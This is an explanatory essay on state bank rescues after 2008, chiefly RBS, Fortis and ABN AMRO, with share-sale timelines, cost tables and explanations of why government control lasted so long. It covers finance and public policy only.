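By 2013 RBS had lost money in every year of state ownership, and politicians began to ask whether the government should have divided it. A split would have moved the bank's worst loans into a separate state-owned "bad bank", as the government had done with Northern Rock's older mortgages. Two members of the Parliamentary Commission, the former chancellor Nigel Lawson and the Archbishop of Canterbury, Justin Welby, pressed for this, according to The Independent's *MPs to spark backlash by saying RBS should be broken up*. Supporters argued that without those loans RBS could lend more and return to private owners sooner. The Commission's final report asked the government to consider a split but did not recommend one, the East Anglian Daily Times reported.

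The headline of Moore's column *If you really want RBS to start lending to firms* went further, calling for full state ownership. That would have prevented private shareholders from gaining when the state overpaid for the bank's bad loans. If a state that owns 80 percent of a bank overpays by £10, private shareholders gain £2 at public expense. But the state would first have had to buy out the private investors, and RBS would have lost the stock market listing that ministers had worked to protect.

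Osborne ordered a review, which the Treasury carried out with the investment bank Rothschild and the asset manager BlackRock. They found that, of RBS's £843 billion of assets, £104 billion earned poor returns or would do badly in a recession. Most of the likely losses were in a pool of £30 billion.

HM Treasury concluded that buying this pool would achieve little. A fair price for taxpayers would have left RBS with slightly less capital in 2016 than if it had kept the loans, because many borrowers were going to repay anyway. A split would have made the bank safer in a severe recession, but the Treasury thought any resulting increase in lending would add at most 0.06 percentage points a year to economic growth, and possibly nothing. Setting up the bad bank would have taken 12 to 18 months, and many borrowers would have had to consent to the transfer of their loans. The European Commission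 would probably also have treated the purchase as a new subsidy and attached conditions.

In a statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2013), Osborne called the benefits "marginal and uncertain". RBS instead created an internal bad bank, with its own accounts and £38 billion of assets to wind down in three years. It also promised to sell Citizens, its American bank, to raise capital.

Moore had predicted that bankers hired by the government would agree with the bankers running RBS. The suspicion was reasonable, but the Treasury also argued from the fact that RBS had got rid of more than £150 billion of unwanted assets since the start of 2010, which left much less for a bad bank to do. The review acknowledged that a split might well have been right in 2008 or even 2010.

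The review is also the best evidence that ownership gave ministers influence over strategy. The Chancellor commissioned it, and the bank published its new plan on the same day the government published the review's findings. The board formally made the decision, but it would have found it hard to announce a plan the Treasury opposed.

### Selling the shares

The state waited almost seven years before selling anything. New banking rules, lawsuits and the bank's own reorganization made its future profits hard to estimate. One of the largest legal disputes was with the FHFA over American mortgage securities. RBS had expected an operating profit of £9.1 billion in 2013 but made a loss of £2.3 billion.

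On August 4, 2015, UKFI sold 5.4 percent of the bank to large investors at 330 pence a share. The state had paid an average of 502 pence, adjusted for a later merger of ten old shares into one. Osborne had already said that the purchase price should not determine when to sell.

Critics objected that the shares were at their lowest in a year, having fallen 8 percent in three days, according to International Business Times' *Loss on Government's RBS stake sale almost doubles to £1.9bn*. The National Audit Office judged that UKFI had handled the sale as well as could reasonably be expected. The discount to the market price was only 2.3 percent. Waiting, as the critics advised, would also have required a lot of patience, since the shares averaged 234 pence in early 2017 and did not regain 330 pence until 2024.

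The next sale, in June 2018, raised £2.5 billion at 271 pence a share. Another in May 2021 raised £1.1 billion at 190 pence. The bank bought back £5.8 billion of shares from the Treasury in five transactions between 2021 and 2024, and the March 2022 purchase took the state's holding below half.

From August 2021 a broker sold small numbers of shares at market prices on ordinary trading days, under what UKGI's *NatWest Group* calls a trading plan or "dribble out". This slower method raised £13.2 billion, more than half of the proceeds. The government had also planned a sale to the public, but a new government cancelled it in 2024 because the discount needed to attract small investors could have cost hundreds of millions of pounds. The government sold its last shares on May 30, 2025.

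### What the rescue cost

The *Government completes exit from NatWest* press release lists what the state received.

| Source of money | £ billion |
|---|---|
| Sales of shares | 24.77 |
| Dividends since 2018 | 4.91 |
| Payments to end the state's special dividend rights | 1.51 |
| Fees for the Asset Protection Scheme | 2.50 |
| Fees for the promise of a further £8 billion | 1.28 |
| Total | 34.98 |

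The UK government recovered about £35 billion from RBS, about £10.5 billion less than the £45.5 billion it put in. Share sales brought in roughly 273 pence for each share bought at 502 pence.

The official shortfall leaves out interest on the money the government borrowed for the rescue. The National Audit Office calculated that by 2015 interest had raised the break-even price from 499 pence, the cost after some early income, to 625 pence. On about nine billion shares, the difference comes to more than £11 billion, so counting interest would at least double the loss.

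John Redwood, a Conservative member of Parliament, called the purchase "a very bad investment". Redwood (2013), in *RBS to do the partial splits*, argued that the government should have broken up RBS when it collapsed and lent money only to the parts that handled payments and deposits. The bank's later results partly support his view. RBS lost more than £50 billion in the nine years from 2008, more than the state's entire investment. The state did better with Lloyds, making a £900 million profit, according to Scottish Financial News' *RBS-owner NatWest returns to full private ownership*.

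The Treasury compares the shortfall with the cost of letting RBS fail. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), ministers said that cost would have "far exceeded" £10.5 billion. According to the press release, the Office for Budget Responsibility also thinks that doing nothing would have cost far more.

This is very likely true, though nobody can say by how much. In October 2008 the Treasury used the International Monetary Fund's averages from past banking crises to estimate that a systemic crisis could cost Britain £280 billion of output over four years. Britain went through much of such a crisis anyway, so the rescue of RBS cannot have prevented all of that loss. But preventing even a twentieth of it would have outweighed the official shortfall.

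Comparing the bailout with doing nothing does not refute Redwood's objection, because he wanted a cheaper rescue that protected depositors and payments and left more of the losses with the bank's investors. The government would have had to separate those services from the rest of a global bank within days, and in October 2008 it had not prepared a way to do that.

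## A failing bank divided between states: Fortis

Fortis was a Belgian-Dutch bank and insurer that nearly collapsed in September 2008, shortly before RBS. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg tried to rescue it together, but gave up within a week and split it along national borders. Belgium passed control of its part to a French bank after seven months. The Dutch state still owned about a fifth of its part, ABN AMRO, in October 2026.

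### A purchase Fortis could not afford

In October 2007 Fortis, RBS and the Spanish bank Santander bought ABN AMRO for about €71 billion and agreed to divide it. Fortis was to get most of the Dutch business for €24 billion. According to The Low Countries (2009), a yearbook on Belgium and the Netherlands, Fortis raised €13.4 billion by selling new shares to its existing shareholders and several billion more in other ways.

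That left less capital than it seems. Suppose a bank pays 24 for a business whose assets exceed its debts by 10. The other 14 is goodwill, an accounting entry for the price paid above book value. Regulators do not count goodwill as capital, because a bank cannot use it to absorb losses. The buyer also needs about 10 of capital to support the loans it acquired. To be as safe as before, it would have to raise nearly all of the 24 from shareholders.

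Fortis planned to fill the gap with asset sales and future profits, which the financial crisis made much harder. It was also losing money on American mortgage securities. In June 2008 it announced that it would strengthen its capital by more than €8 billion, partly by cancelling a dividend, and its share price fell sharply. The shares, which had traded at around €23 at the time of the purchase, were worth €0.69 on December 1, 2008.

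### No single authority

Fortis had two parent companies, one Belgian and one Dutch. Its main bank, in Brussels, owned a Dutch bank and a Luxembourg bank. Each country's officials had authority over the companies in their own territory, and none could take charge of the whole group the way the FHFA had just taken charge of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

Belgium could not seize its own part either. George (2024) explains in *Belgium*, a case study of the rescue, that the government had no legal authority to impose losses on a failed bank's shareholders or creditors. It had to buy what it wanted from a willing seller.

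The lack of a common authority also made it hard to agree on who should pay. If saving a bank costs 9 and its collapse would cost each of three countries 4, together they would avoid a loss of 12 by spending 9, but no country would spend 9 alone to avoid a loss of 4. Countries in this position need a rule for sharing the bill, and in 2008 they had none. The *Report and recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2009), from the Basel Committee, an international body of bank regulators, found that countries had designed their crisis procedures mainly for domestic failures and to limit losses at home.

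### The rescue of September 28

By late September, depositors were withdrawing money and other banks were reluctant to lend to Fortis. Officials from the three countries and the European Central Bank met over the weekend and announced an €11.2 billion investment on Sunday, September 28. Each government would invest in Fortis's bank in its own country. The table shows this plan and the purchases that replaced it.

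| Date in 2008 | State | € billion | In return for |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 28 | Belgium | 4.7 | 49 percent of the main bank in Brussels |
| September 28 | Netherlands | 4.0 (never paid) | 49 percent of the Dutch bank |
| September 28 | Luxembourg | 2.5 | A loan convertible into 49 percent of the Luxembourg bank |
| October 3 | Netherlands | 16.8 | All the Dutch banking and insurance businesses, including Fortis's share of ABN AMRO |
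| October 5–6 | Belgium | 4.7 | The rest of the main bank |

The announcement did not stop the run. The joint plan then fragmented, according to Yale New Bagehot's *Ad Hoc Capital Injections*, a survey of bank rescues.

The plan had several weaknesses. It gave Fortis €11.2 billion in capital, but the immediate danger was that Fortis would run out of cash. The sum was also small for a bank that owed hundreds of billions, much of it repayable at short notice. None of the three states took a majority stake, so depositors could not be sure that any government would support the bank if its condition worsened. Fortis also had to sell its share of ABN AMRO at a large loss, less than a year after buying it. The obvious Dutch buyer, the bank and insurer ING, decided against an offer because, as Life Insurance International reported, the deal "would not meet its financial requirements".

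### The split

On Friday, October 3, the Dutch government withdrew its promise of €4 billion and announced that it had bought all of Fortis's Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion, including €4 billion for insurance. The finance ministry could now back these businesses without asking Brussels for anything.

Belgium was left with a smaller bank that was still losing deposits. Over the weekend it bought the remaining half of the bank for another €4.7 billion and agreed to sell 75 percent of it to the large French bank BNP Paribas, which would pay in its own shares. BNP Paribas would also buy the Belgian insurance business. Luxembourg kept about a third of its local bank and let BNP Paribas take the rest. The Fortis parent companies would keep the sale proceeds, some insurance businesses abroad and a portfolio of troubled American securities.

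Splitting the group along national borders settled who should pay, since each government paid for the bank its own citizens used. But the boards had sold most of the group in three days, with hardly any competition between buyers and without a shareholder vote.

### What the ministers had skipped

About 2,000 shareholders went to court. They lost at first, but on December 12, 2008, the Brussels Court of Appeal ruled that the board could not dispose of most of the group without asking them. The court ordered a shareholder vote on the October sales, barred Belgium from transferring its shares in the bank to BNP Paribas until mid-February, and appointed experts to examine the deals. The ruling was provisional, made in urgent proceedings, and the court did not find that the prices were unfair.

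The Belgian government argued that it had no time for a shareholder vote. A shareholders' meeting requires weeks of notice, and Fortis might not have lasted until the Monday. That is a serious objection to holding a vote during a run, but Britain and the United States had already passed laws that let officials take over Northern Rock, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac without one. Belgian ministers relied on ordinary company law, which still gave shareholders a say.

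The ruling brought down the government. A week later, the president of Belgium's highest court reported strong indications that people around Prime Minister Yves Leterme had tried to influence the judges. Leterme denied wrongdoing but offered his government's resignation on December 19, and Herman Van Rompuy replaced him at the end of the month.

On February 11, 2009, shareholders narrowly voted down the deals with Belgium and BNP Paribas. They also rejected the sale to the Netherlands, but the Dutch government considered its purchase complete and kept the businesses. The vote therefore affected only the sale that the court had frozen.

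Belgium and BNP Paribas then improved their offer, mainly by letting the Fortis parent keep 75 percent of the Belgian insurance business. Shareholders approved the new terms at the end of April, and the sale closed on May 12. The bank stayed open during the delay because Belgium already owned nearly all of it and could keep supporting it while the parent's shareholders argued.

Other lawsuits concerned what Fortis had told investors about its finances in 2007 and 2008. The parent company, now called Ageas and purely an insurer, agreed in 2016 to pay €1.2 billion. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to approve the settlement, partly because it favored shareholders who had joined the claimant groups over those who had not. In July 2018 the court declared an improved settlement of €1.3 billion binding. The money came from Ageas and its insurers, not the governments. It compensated shareholders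 for misleading information and did not reopen the takeover.

Both countries later passed laws that allowed the state to take over a failing bank's shares or assets, a power they had lacked. Belgium passed its law in 2010. The Netherlands passed its own in 2012 and used it the next year to expropriate SNS Reaal, another bank and insurer.

### Belgium after the sale

Belgium had controlled Fortis Bank for about seven months, and would probably have given up control several months earlier if the court had not intervened. It remained an investor for much longer, since it still owned 25 percent of the bank and the sale had made it one of the largest shareholders in BNP Paribas.

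George reports that Belgium has since sold the 25 percent holding for €3.2 billion and roughly half of its BNP Paribas shares for €4.1 billion. Its remaining 5.1 percent of BNP Paribas was worth about €3.4 billion in October 2023. The total is €10.7 billion, compared with the €9.4 billion Belgium paid for the bank in 2008. This comparison leaves out dividends, borrowing costs, and Belgium's investment in a separate company that took over the American securities.

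### The Dutch state as owner

The Netherlands had no buyer, and the businesses it had bought were not ready to sell. Fortis had held its part of ABN AMRO through RFS, a company it shared with RBS and Santander, so the state first had to separate its businesses from theirs. It then merged ABN AMRO with the Dutch bank it had acquired from Fortis. Some parts of the joint purchase took longer to settle, and the winding up of RFS made the Dutch state a shareholder in Saudi British Bank, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2020).

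Like Britain, the Netherlands tried to keep its ministers out of the bank's business. According to the Staatscourant (2012), the official gazette, the government and parliament agreed that ABN AMRO should operate as much like a normal company as possible, and that this required limiting the finance minister's influence. The state put its shares into a foundation, NLFI, which votes them and advises on when to sell, but the minister still decides whether to sell.

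ABN AMRO announced in May 2025 that NLFI no longer had to approve new share issues, because its stake had fallen below one-third. The state had thus kept a veto over share issues for more than a year and a half after losing its majority.

| Date | Dutch state's share of ABN AMRO |
|---|---|
| Before November 2015 | 100 percent |
| November 2015, stock market listing | 77 percent |
| September 2017 | 56 percent |
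| September 2023 | Below 50 percent |
| July 2025 | 30.5 percent |
| July 2026 | 20.5 percent |
| October 2026 | 20.7 percent, with a plan to reach 10.5 percent |

The longest delay came after the listing. NLFI's *Publications* shows three large sales of ABN AMRO shares in the ten months to September 2017, then none for more than four years. The shares did poorly for much of that time. Regular sales on the stock market began only in February 2023, when the finance ministry approved a program of small daily sales like the one Britain was using for NatWest. That September, the ministry told parliament in *Staatsdeelnemingen Fortis en ABN AMRO* (2023) that the state had lost its majority, almost fifteen years after the purchase.

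The government sold the insurance business much faster. It listed the company in June 2016 under the name ASR and sold its last shares fifteen months later.

On October 7, 2026, NLFI announced that it would roughly halve the state's remaining stake in ABN AMRO. Nieuws.nl's *Staat verlaagt belang in ABN AMRO naar 10,5 procent* (2026) reports that Bank of America's European securities arm will sell the shares under a pre-agreed plan, which ends once the maximum number has been sold. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Verkoopprogramma certificaten ABN AMRO* (2026), the stake had risen slightly since July because ABN AMRO had cancelled some of its own shares. Selling a similar amount under the previous plan took about ten and a half months. At that pace, the new plan would finish in the late summer of 2027. The government has given no date for selling the rest.

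The share price may not be the only reason for the target. DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that some of NLFI's rights would lapse only when its stake fell below 10 percent, so a holding of 10.5 percent would have preserved them. NLFI and ABN AMRO amended their agreement the day before the October announcement.

### What the Netherlands got back

For years the Dutch finance ministry expected a loss. In a September 2024 letter, the finance minister told parliament that the state would need €31.49 for each remaining ABN AMRO share to recover its capital (Rijksoverheid, 2024). The share price was then €15.17, and the minister said it was unrealistic to expect it to reach €31.49 in the short term. By July 2026 it had risen to €38.09, and the ministry's accounts for that month show that the state's receipts and outlays were nearly equal (Ministerie van Financiën, *Afronding verkoopprogramma ABN AMRO*,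 2026).

| Item | € billion |
|---|---|
| Capital paid in | −21.7 |
| Interest on the state's borrowing | −6.4 |
| Sales of shares | 15.1 |
| Dividends | 6.8 |
| Market value of the remaining shares | 6.4 |
| Result, from unrounded figures | 0.3 |

Excluding interest and dividends, the state was still €0.2 billion short. Britain did much worse at RBS, losing about £10.5 billion before interest. But the Dutch accounts cover only ABN AMRO. According to Court of Audit figures published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the state paid in €28.0 billion in capital for everything it acquired from Fortis.

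The break-even price had meanwhile risen from €31.49 to €39.10, because each share sold below it leaves more to recover from the rest. NLFI (2026) reported that its latest program had sold 80.7 million shares for €2.46 billion, or about €30.50 each. At the July price, those shares would have brought in roughly €600 million more.

Nobody could have counted on that rise, and the minister's position was that the state is not an investor and should not hold shares in the hope of a profit. Selling may also have helped the price. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch state close to breaking even on ABN Amro bailout*, cites an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar who thought the shares had risen partly because a bank with less state ownership has more freedom to cut costs. The analyst also pointed to speculation about bank takeovers across Europe, so it is hard to say how much of the gain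 came from the state's withdrawal. But if the analyst is even partly right, a government that waits for a better price before selling may be holding the price down.

### Seven months and fifteen years

Belgium and the Netherlands took over parts of Fortis within days of each other, after the same run. Belgium kept majority control for seven months and the Netherlands for almost fifteen years, so the severity of the group's failure explains little of the difference.

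The Belgian part was easier to sell than the Dutch part. Belgium had a working bank and a buyer, while the Netherlands had a share of a bank that three owners were still dividing, and ING had just turned it down. This explains why the Dutch state kept its part for the first few years, but not why it still held shares after 2015, when ABN AMRO was an ordinary listed company and the state could have sold faster at a lower price.

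Belgium also let one of its largest banks pass to a French owner, BNP Paribas, while the Dutch government kept its bank. In the worst month of the crisis, Belgium accepted BNP Paribas shares rather than holding out for cash. This let it hand over control at once and still gain if bank prices recovered. The Netherlands remained responsible for its bank while it waited for a similar recovery.

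## How long temporary control lasts, and why

Governments nearly always describe the takeover of a failing firm as temporary. S&P Global Ratings' *Rescued European Banks* (2023), a survey of 29 banks, reports that governments intended control to be temporary in every case. Ten to fifteen years after most of the rescues, governments had sold their entire stakes in fewer than half of those banks. How bad that record looks depends partly on when one considers control to have ended.

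### When control begins and ends

State control begins when officials can choose a firm's board or give the firm orders. In a conservatorship, that is the day the conservator takes office, and in a share purchase, it is the day the state comes to own more than half the shares.

The end of control is harder to date. Britain acquired a majority of RBS in December 2008. It sold its first shares after six years and eight months, lost its majority after thirteen years and three months, and sold its last share after sixteen and a half years. Losing the majority is the best marker of the end of control, but the state can keep considerable influence afterward. After its stake in ABN AMRO fell below 50 percent, the Dutch state kept its veto over new share issues until the stake fell below one-third, and some other rights were to last until it fell below 10 percent.

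The U.S. government controls Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as conservator without owning their ordinary shares. If it released them and then exercised its warrants, it would own 79.9 percent of them and would have to sell those shares. Britain took almost ten years from its first sale to sell a holding of about that size in RBS.

### Eleven rescues

The table adds six rescues to the cases already described. Continental Illinois was one of the largest American banks when depositors ran from it in 1984, and the FDIC took about 80 percent of it. Sweden already owned most of Nordbanken when it bought out the private shareholders in 1992, and the bank later became part of Nordea, a Nordic group. Japan nationalized the Long-Term Credit Bank in October 1998 and sold it to American investors sixteen months later, but the government kept preferred shares and did not recover the last of its money until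 2025.

Ireland rescued Allied Irish Banks in stages and held a majority of its shares by the end of 2010. Germany supported Commerzbank, which needed €18 billion of capital after buying a rival, but never held more than a large minority stake. Switzerland exited fastest. It bought UBS securities that would convert into shares and sold them within a year.

| Firm | State's control or stake began | First sale | Majority or legal control ended | Last holding sold | Years from start to last holding |
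|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois (US) | 1984 | 1986 | Between 1986 and 1991 | 1991 | 7 |
| Nordbanken (Sweden) | 1992 | 1995 | About 1997 | 2013 | 21 |
| Long-Term Credit Bank (Japan) | October 1998 | March 2000 | March 2000 | July 2025 | 27 |
| Northern Rock (UK) | February 2008 | January 2012 | January 2012 for the new bank, October 2021 for the rest | October 2021 | 14 |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (US) | September 2008 | None | Open | Open | 18 so far |
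| Fortis Bank (Belgium) | October 2008 | May 2009 | May 2009 | Open: BNP Paribas shares taken as payment | 18 so far |
| ABN AMRO (Netherlands) | October 2008 | November 2015 | September 2023 | Open: 20.7 percent in October 2026 | 18 so far |
| UBS (Switzerland) | 2008 | 2009 | Never a majority | 2009 | Under 1 |
| RBS (UK) | December 2008 | August 2015 | March 2022 | May 2025 | 16.5 |
| Commerzbank (Germany) | 2008 | 2013 | Never a majority | Open: just over 13 percent in November 2026 | 18 so far |
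| Allied Irish Banks (Ireland) | December 2010 | June 2017 | June 2023 | June 2025 | 14.5 |

The median duration in this table depends on whether open cases are counted. Among the seven rescues that have ended completely, the median time until the state gave up its last holding is fourteen and a half years. That figure leaves out the four open cases, which include some of the longest. When all eleven are counted, the middle case is still open after about eighteen years, so the median will be at least that long.

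Counting Belgium's exit as complete in 2013 instead, when it sold its last shares in Fortis Bank itself, lowers the median to sixteen and a half years. If the endpoint is the end of majority or legal control, nine cases qualify, treating Northern Rock's as ending in 2021, and their median is about twelve and a half years.

These medians show that control lasting more than a decade was common among well-known rescues, but they do not give the odds for the next one. Rescues often become famous because they drag on. Most of these also began in the same few months and then faced the same weak market for bank shares, so the eleven cases are far from independent.

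### What larger samples show

Igan, Moussawi and colleagues (2019) tracked state support for 1,114 financial institutions in 37 countries from 2007 to 2017, including largely forgotten rescues, in *The Long Shadow of the Global Financial Crisis*. They explain in a VoxEU article that earlier research had little data on what governments held after the initial rescue.

Fewer than a third of the governments that intervened in banks had fully sold their stakes by the end of 2017, but the average stake across banks had fallen from 26 percent of equity to 2.6 percent. That average counts every bank equally, regardless of size, and 707 of the 1,114 institutions were American, most of them small. The U.S. government recovered nearly all the money it had invested in them within a few years, and $47 million remained outstanding in 2017.

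The American record would look much worse if the dataset included Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The dataset may also overstate how fully some governments have exited. It lists Austria as fully out, but some stakes passed to state vehicles that the researchers could not track, and Austria still held a lot of bad loans.

S&P's survey is the better guide to systemic firms because it covers only European banks, most of them large. It lists 12 of 29 government exits as complete by December 2023. The figure was probably 13, because the table lists the Slovenian bank Abanka as wholly state-owned, although the notes record its sale in 2020. Britain and Ireland have since sold their last shares in RBS and Allied Irish Banks, bringing the total to at least 15.

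The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers thought governments might take up to seven years to sell all their bank stakes, according to GlobalCapital's *Seven Years For Govts. To Shake Off Bank Stakes*. But seven years after rescuing RBS and ABN AMRO, governments had only just begun selling their shares in the two banks.

### Waiting for the purchase price

Each of the six common explanations for these delays fits at least one case well. A better test is to check each one against cases where control lasted a long time without the supposed cause or ended quickly despite it.

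The most familiar explanation is that ministers will not sell for less than the state paid. A sale turns a paper loss into a realized one that the opposition can quote, and S&P lists this reluctance among the reasons for slow exits. The Dutch government's 2013 takeover of SNS Bank fits this explanation fairly well. Ten years later the government still owned all of the bank and wanted to recover its €2.7 billion, of which it had received €1.29 billion in dividends and other payouts. NLFI was still publishing progress reports on the bank, now called ASN Bank, in June 2026. Price may not be the only reason, since S&P also found that the government did not consider the bank ready for sale.

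The longer a government waits to recover its money, the higher the share price it needs, because interest accumulates on what it borrowed. Suppose it borrows at 3 percent to buy a share for 502 pence, the average price Britain paid for RBS. If the share pays no dividends, the government must sell it for about 617 pence (502 × 1.03⁷) after seven years to cover the purchase and the interest.

| Years held | Break-even price in pence |
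|---|---|
| 0 | 502 |
| 3 | 549 |
| 7 | 617 |
| 10 | 675 |
| 16 | 806 |

The National Audit Office put the break-even price for RBS shares at 625 pence in 2015, when they were selling for 330. The shares would have had to rise 87 percent immediately to reach 617 pence. If the state had waited another five years, the target would have been 716 pence, and the shares would have had to gain about 17 percent a year to reach it.

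The purchase price is also irrelevant to whether the state should sell. If the share trades at 330 pence and the state borrows at 3 percent, keeping it for another year makes sense only if the state expects it to be worth more than about 340 pence by then, including dividends. This is true whether the state paid 502 pence or 50. A government that insists on breaking even will keep its worst investments the longest, because it will sell the successful ones first.

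A weak share price seems to have delayed Britain's sales of its RBS shares without preventing them. Britain waited almost three years after the first sale before selling more, and the shares averaged only 234 pence in early 2017. It still sold some of its shares for as little as 190 pence.

A profit does not guarantee a quick exit either. Ireland received €6.7 billion from Bank of Ireland after investing €4.7 billion, but took thirteen years to sell its whole stake. Belgium gave up control of Fortis Bank after seven months, in the worst market for bank shares in decades. Price seems to have mattered more for the quarter of the bank it kept. It sold that stake in 2013, when it could announce an expected profit of about €900 million, according to Expatica's *BNP Paribas buys Belgian govt local unit stake for 3.25 bn euros*.

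Belgium also had BNP Paribas shares from the original deal. Retail Banker International reports that Belgium cut that holding from 7.8 to 5.1 percent as rising interest rates lifted bank valuations. A need for cash may end the wait to sell the rest. Di Michele's *Bnp Paribas suffers on the Paris stock exchange* cites a report that the government was considering selling its remaining shares to pay for defense.

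### Income and policy use

A government may also keep a firm because it finds the firm useful. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac paid the Treasury nearly all their profits for years, and in 2026 the administration turned to them to lower mortgage rates. A few governments have openly decided to keep part of a rescued bank. S&P reports that Iceland planned to hold at least 34 percent of Landsbankinn for financial stability. S&P also expected Luxembourg to keep its 10 percent of Banque Internationale à Luxembourg, whose main owner is Chinese.

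Germany eventually used its Commerzbank shares to resist UniCredit, an Italian bank that had built up a holding of almost 50 percent in Commerzbank by July 2026. *Merz vänder* (Andersen 2026) reports that the government called this unacceptable and refused to sell its own shares, then said in August that it might sell after all. On November 19 the government dropped its opposition to the deal, which *Commerzbank welcomes UniCredit commitments after Berlin agreement* (Euronews 2026) describes as one of Europe's biggest cross-border banking deals in years.

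In return, UniCredit had promised that Commerzbank would stay listed and based in Frankfurt, make its main decisions in Germany and expand its business with medium-sized German companies, according to trend.at's *Einigung mit Unicredit bei Commerzbank-Übernahme* (2026). UniCredit's chief executive wrote that these commitments gave the state a basis for selling its shares. The finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, did not respond to that point.

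The shares' contribution to this result is hard to judge, because a government can pressure a foreign buyer without owning shares in the target. But the state also had two representatives on Commerzbank's supervisory board, and UniCredit wanted an orderly handover there. The takeover fight began about two years earlier, so it cannot explain why Germany had kept its shares for the fifteen years before that.

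RBS is the main case against this explanation. Ministers wanted it to lend more to businesses but mostly failed to make it do so. S&P believes that, in general, governments did not try to control the strategies of the European banks they rescued. The state sold most of its RBS shares from 2018 onward, even though the bank had finally become a source of income and paid it £4.9 billion in dividends over the same period.

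### A guarantee the business needs

Some firms cannot easily operate without the state's backing. Releasing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from conservatorship could reduce investors' confidence and raise mortgage rates, and few administrations would want to be blamed for that.

Northern Rock's old mortgages also depended on the state's credit, which may have prolonged government ownership. The Treasury's guarantees ended in 2020, when the company repaid its last outside creditors, and the government sold the remaining loans the next year.

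Ordinary banks are different because much of their public protection does not depend on who owns them. Deposit insurance covers customers of both private and state-owned banks, and a central bank can lend to either. In 2015, S&P stopped assuming that most European governments would rescue their banks again, and it found that later sales of state shares rarely affected a bank's credit rating. So ABN AMRO, RBS and Allied Irish Banks could probably have returned to private owners years earlier without losing customers or funding. The need for a guarantee is a good explanation for the long government control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but not for the banks' slow return to private ownership.

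### No date in the law

The 2008 Act sets no deadline for ending the conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so they continue if Congress and the administration do nothing. Frame, Fuster and colleagues (2015) observed that the conservatorships had proved easier to start than to end.

A deadline can work if missing it has consequences the government wants to avoid. The German states of Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein put €3 billion into HSH Nordbank in 2009, and the European Commission later required them to sell it. If they had failed, the bank would have had to stop taking new business and wind itself down. They sold it to private equity firms for €1 billion in 2018. The threat of closure probably helped produce a sale, although buyers who know the owner has to sell can offer less.

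Most deadlines were less strict than this. When the European Commission approved bank rescues, it often set a date for the state to sell, but S&P writes that these dates were "routinely pushed back". The Commission had little reason to force a sale that would damage a bank it had just allowed a government to save. Switzerland and Belgium had no legal deadline but sold quickly because each could find buyers.

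Writing an expiry date into a rescue law would probably achieve little unless the law also specified what happens on that date. This is difficult for a systemic firm, because the outcome has to be bad enough to make politicians act but safe enough that they would let it happen. Closing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on a fixed day would be bad enough but too dangerous for politicians to allow, so everyone would expect an extension.

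### People who gain from the present arrangement

Control may last because home buyers, builders and mortgage lenders benefit from the cheap and reliable funding that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac provide under conservatorship. Frame and colleagues found broad agreement in 2015 that a private system should replace the two firms, but disagreement over how to protect taxpayers while keeping both the 30-year fixed-rate mortgage and affordable home ownership. Each proposed replacement threatened somebody's interests. The groups that benefit from conservatorship do not have to campaign for it, because they can keep it by blocking a replacement bill, which takes far fewer votes than passing one.

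On the other side, Bill Ackman and other shareholders have been pressing for a generous release, from which they stand to make a great deal of money. They did not get one in 2025, even with a sympathetic administration. *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae* (Pascus, 2026) gives several reasons for the failure, which involve President Trump and the FHFA's director, Bill Pulte. That suggests the priorities of a few officials mattered as well as the balance of lobbying.

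It is difficult to find anyone who gained much from the state's ownership of RBS, and the bank's small-business customers certainly did not. S&P notes that voters do not care about the sale of bank shares, which may explain the delay in selling RBS better than lobbying does. Ministers could expect bad headlines for selling at a loss but no attention for waiting.

A group with a lot to lose cannot always keep the state involved, as the Commerzbank case shows. UniCredit plans to cut about 7,000 jobs there. Employee representatives feared heavy losses, but Klingbeil made no specific commitment on compulsory layoffs when he announced the agreement.

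### Lawsuits

Lawsuits can slow an exit by leaving buyers unsure what they would get. Fortis shareholders won a court order in December 2008 that froze the sale to BNP Paribas, and Belgium had to keep the bank for several more months. Under the 2021 agreement, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could be released without the Treasury's approval only if the major lawsuits had ended, among other conditions. RBS had to settle American claims over mortgage securities before investors could judge its future profits.

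A shareholder lawsuit seems able to hold up an exit only if it challenges the sale itself, as the Fortis shareholders' case did. Northern Rock's shareholders were still fighting their case in Strasbourg when Virgin Money bought the new bank in January 2012, but they wanted compensation from the government, and winning would not have given them the bank back.

Litigation is also a weaker explanation than it once was for why Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac remain in conservatorship, because courts had decided the most important cases by July 2026. Three months later, Mueller reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still found the effects of changing the firms' ownership "unclear".

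### The case for patience

A long period of control may have been sensible, though each of these explanations treats it as something that went wrong. S&P points out that governments were not distressed sellers and could wait. Many of the banks were also not ready to be sold because they had bad loans to clear, and RBS in particular needed a very complicated reorganization. Low interest rates and stricter capital rules then held down the value of bank shares for years.

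The figures from Igan and colleagues partly support this. Governments reduced their stakes faster in banks that were better capitalized, more profitable and more liquid, and in countries where the economy recovered sooner. But for banks with more than $50 billion in assets, which matter most here, the link between a bank's financial health and the state's exit was not statistically significant. The sample included far fewer of these banks, so it may have been too small to detect a link.

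Waiting to sell has sometimes paid very well. ABN AMRO's shares sold for €17.75 at its stock market listing in November 2015. In September 2024 they were worth €15.17, so an owner who had held them for almost nine years had gained only dividends. By July 2026 they had reached €38.09. Dutch patience would therefore have looked like a failure in 2024 and shrewd two years later, although the policy had barely changed.

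Results like these suggest that waiting to sell is closer to betting on bank shares with borrowed money than to careful management. A government can reasonably hold out for a better price if it knows something specific, such as that a bank is about to finish its reorganization. It has much less reason to think it can predict the banking industry's share prices ten years ahead. The countries studied by Igan and colleagues collectively received more in dividends and fees than they paid in interest on the money they borrowed for the rescues, but only just over half of them did so individually.

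The size of the holdings is a better reason to sell slowly, since selling most of a large bank at once would push down the price. But once Britain began selling RBS shares in small daily amounts, it raised £13.2 billion in under four years. Several years of repairs followed by a gradual sale would justify perhaps ten of the sixteen and a half years that Britain held RBS shares.

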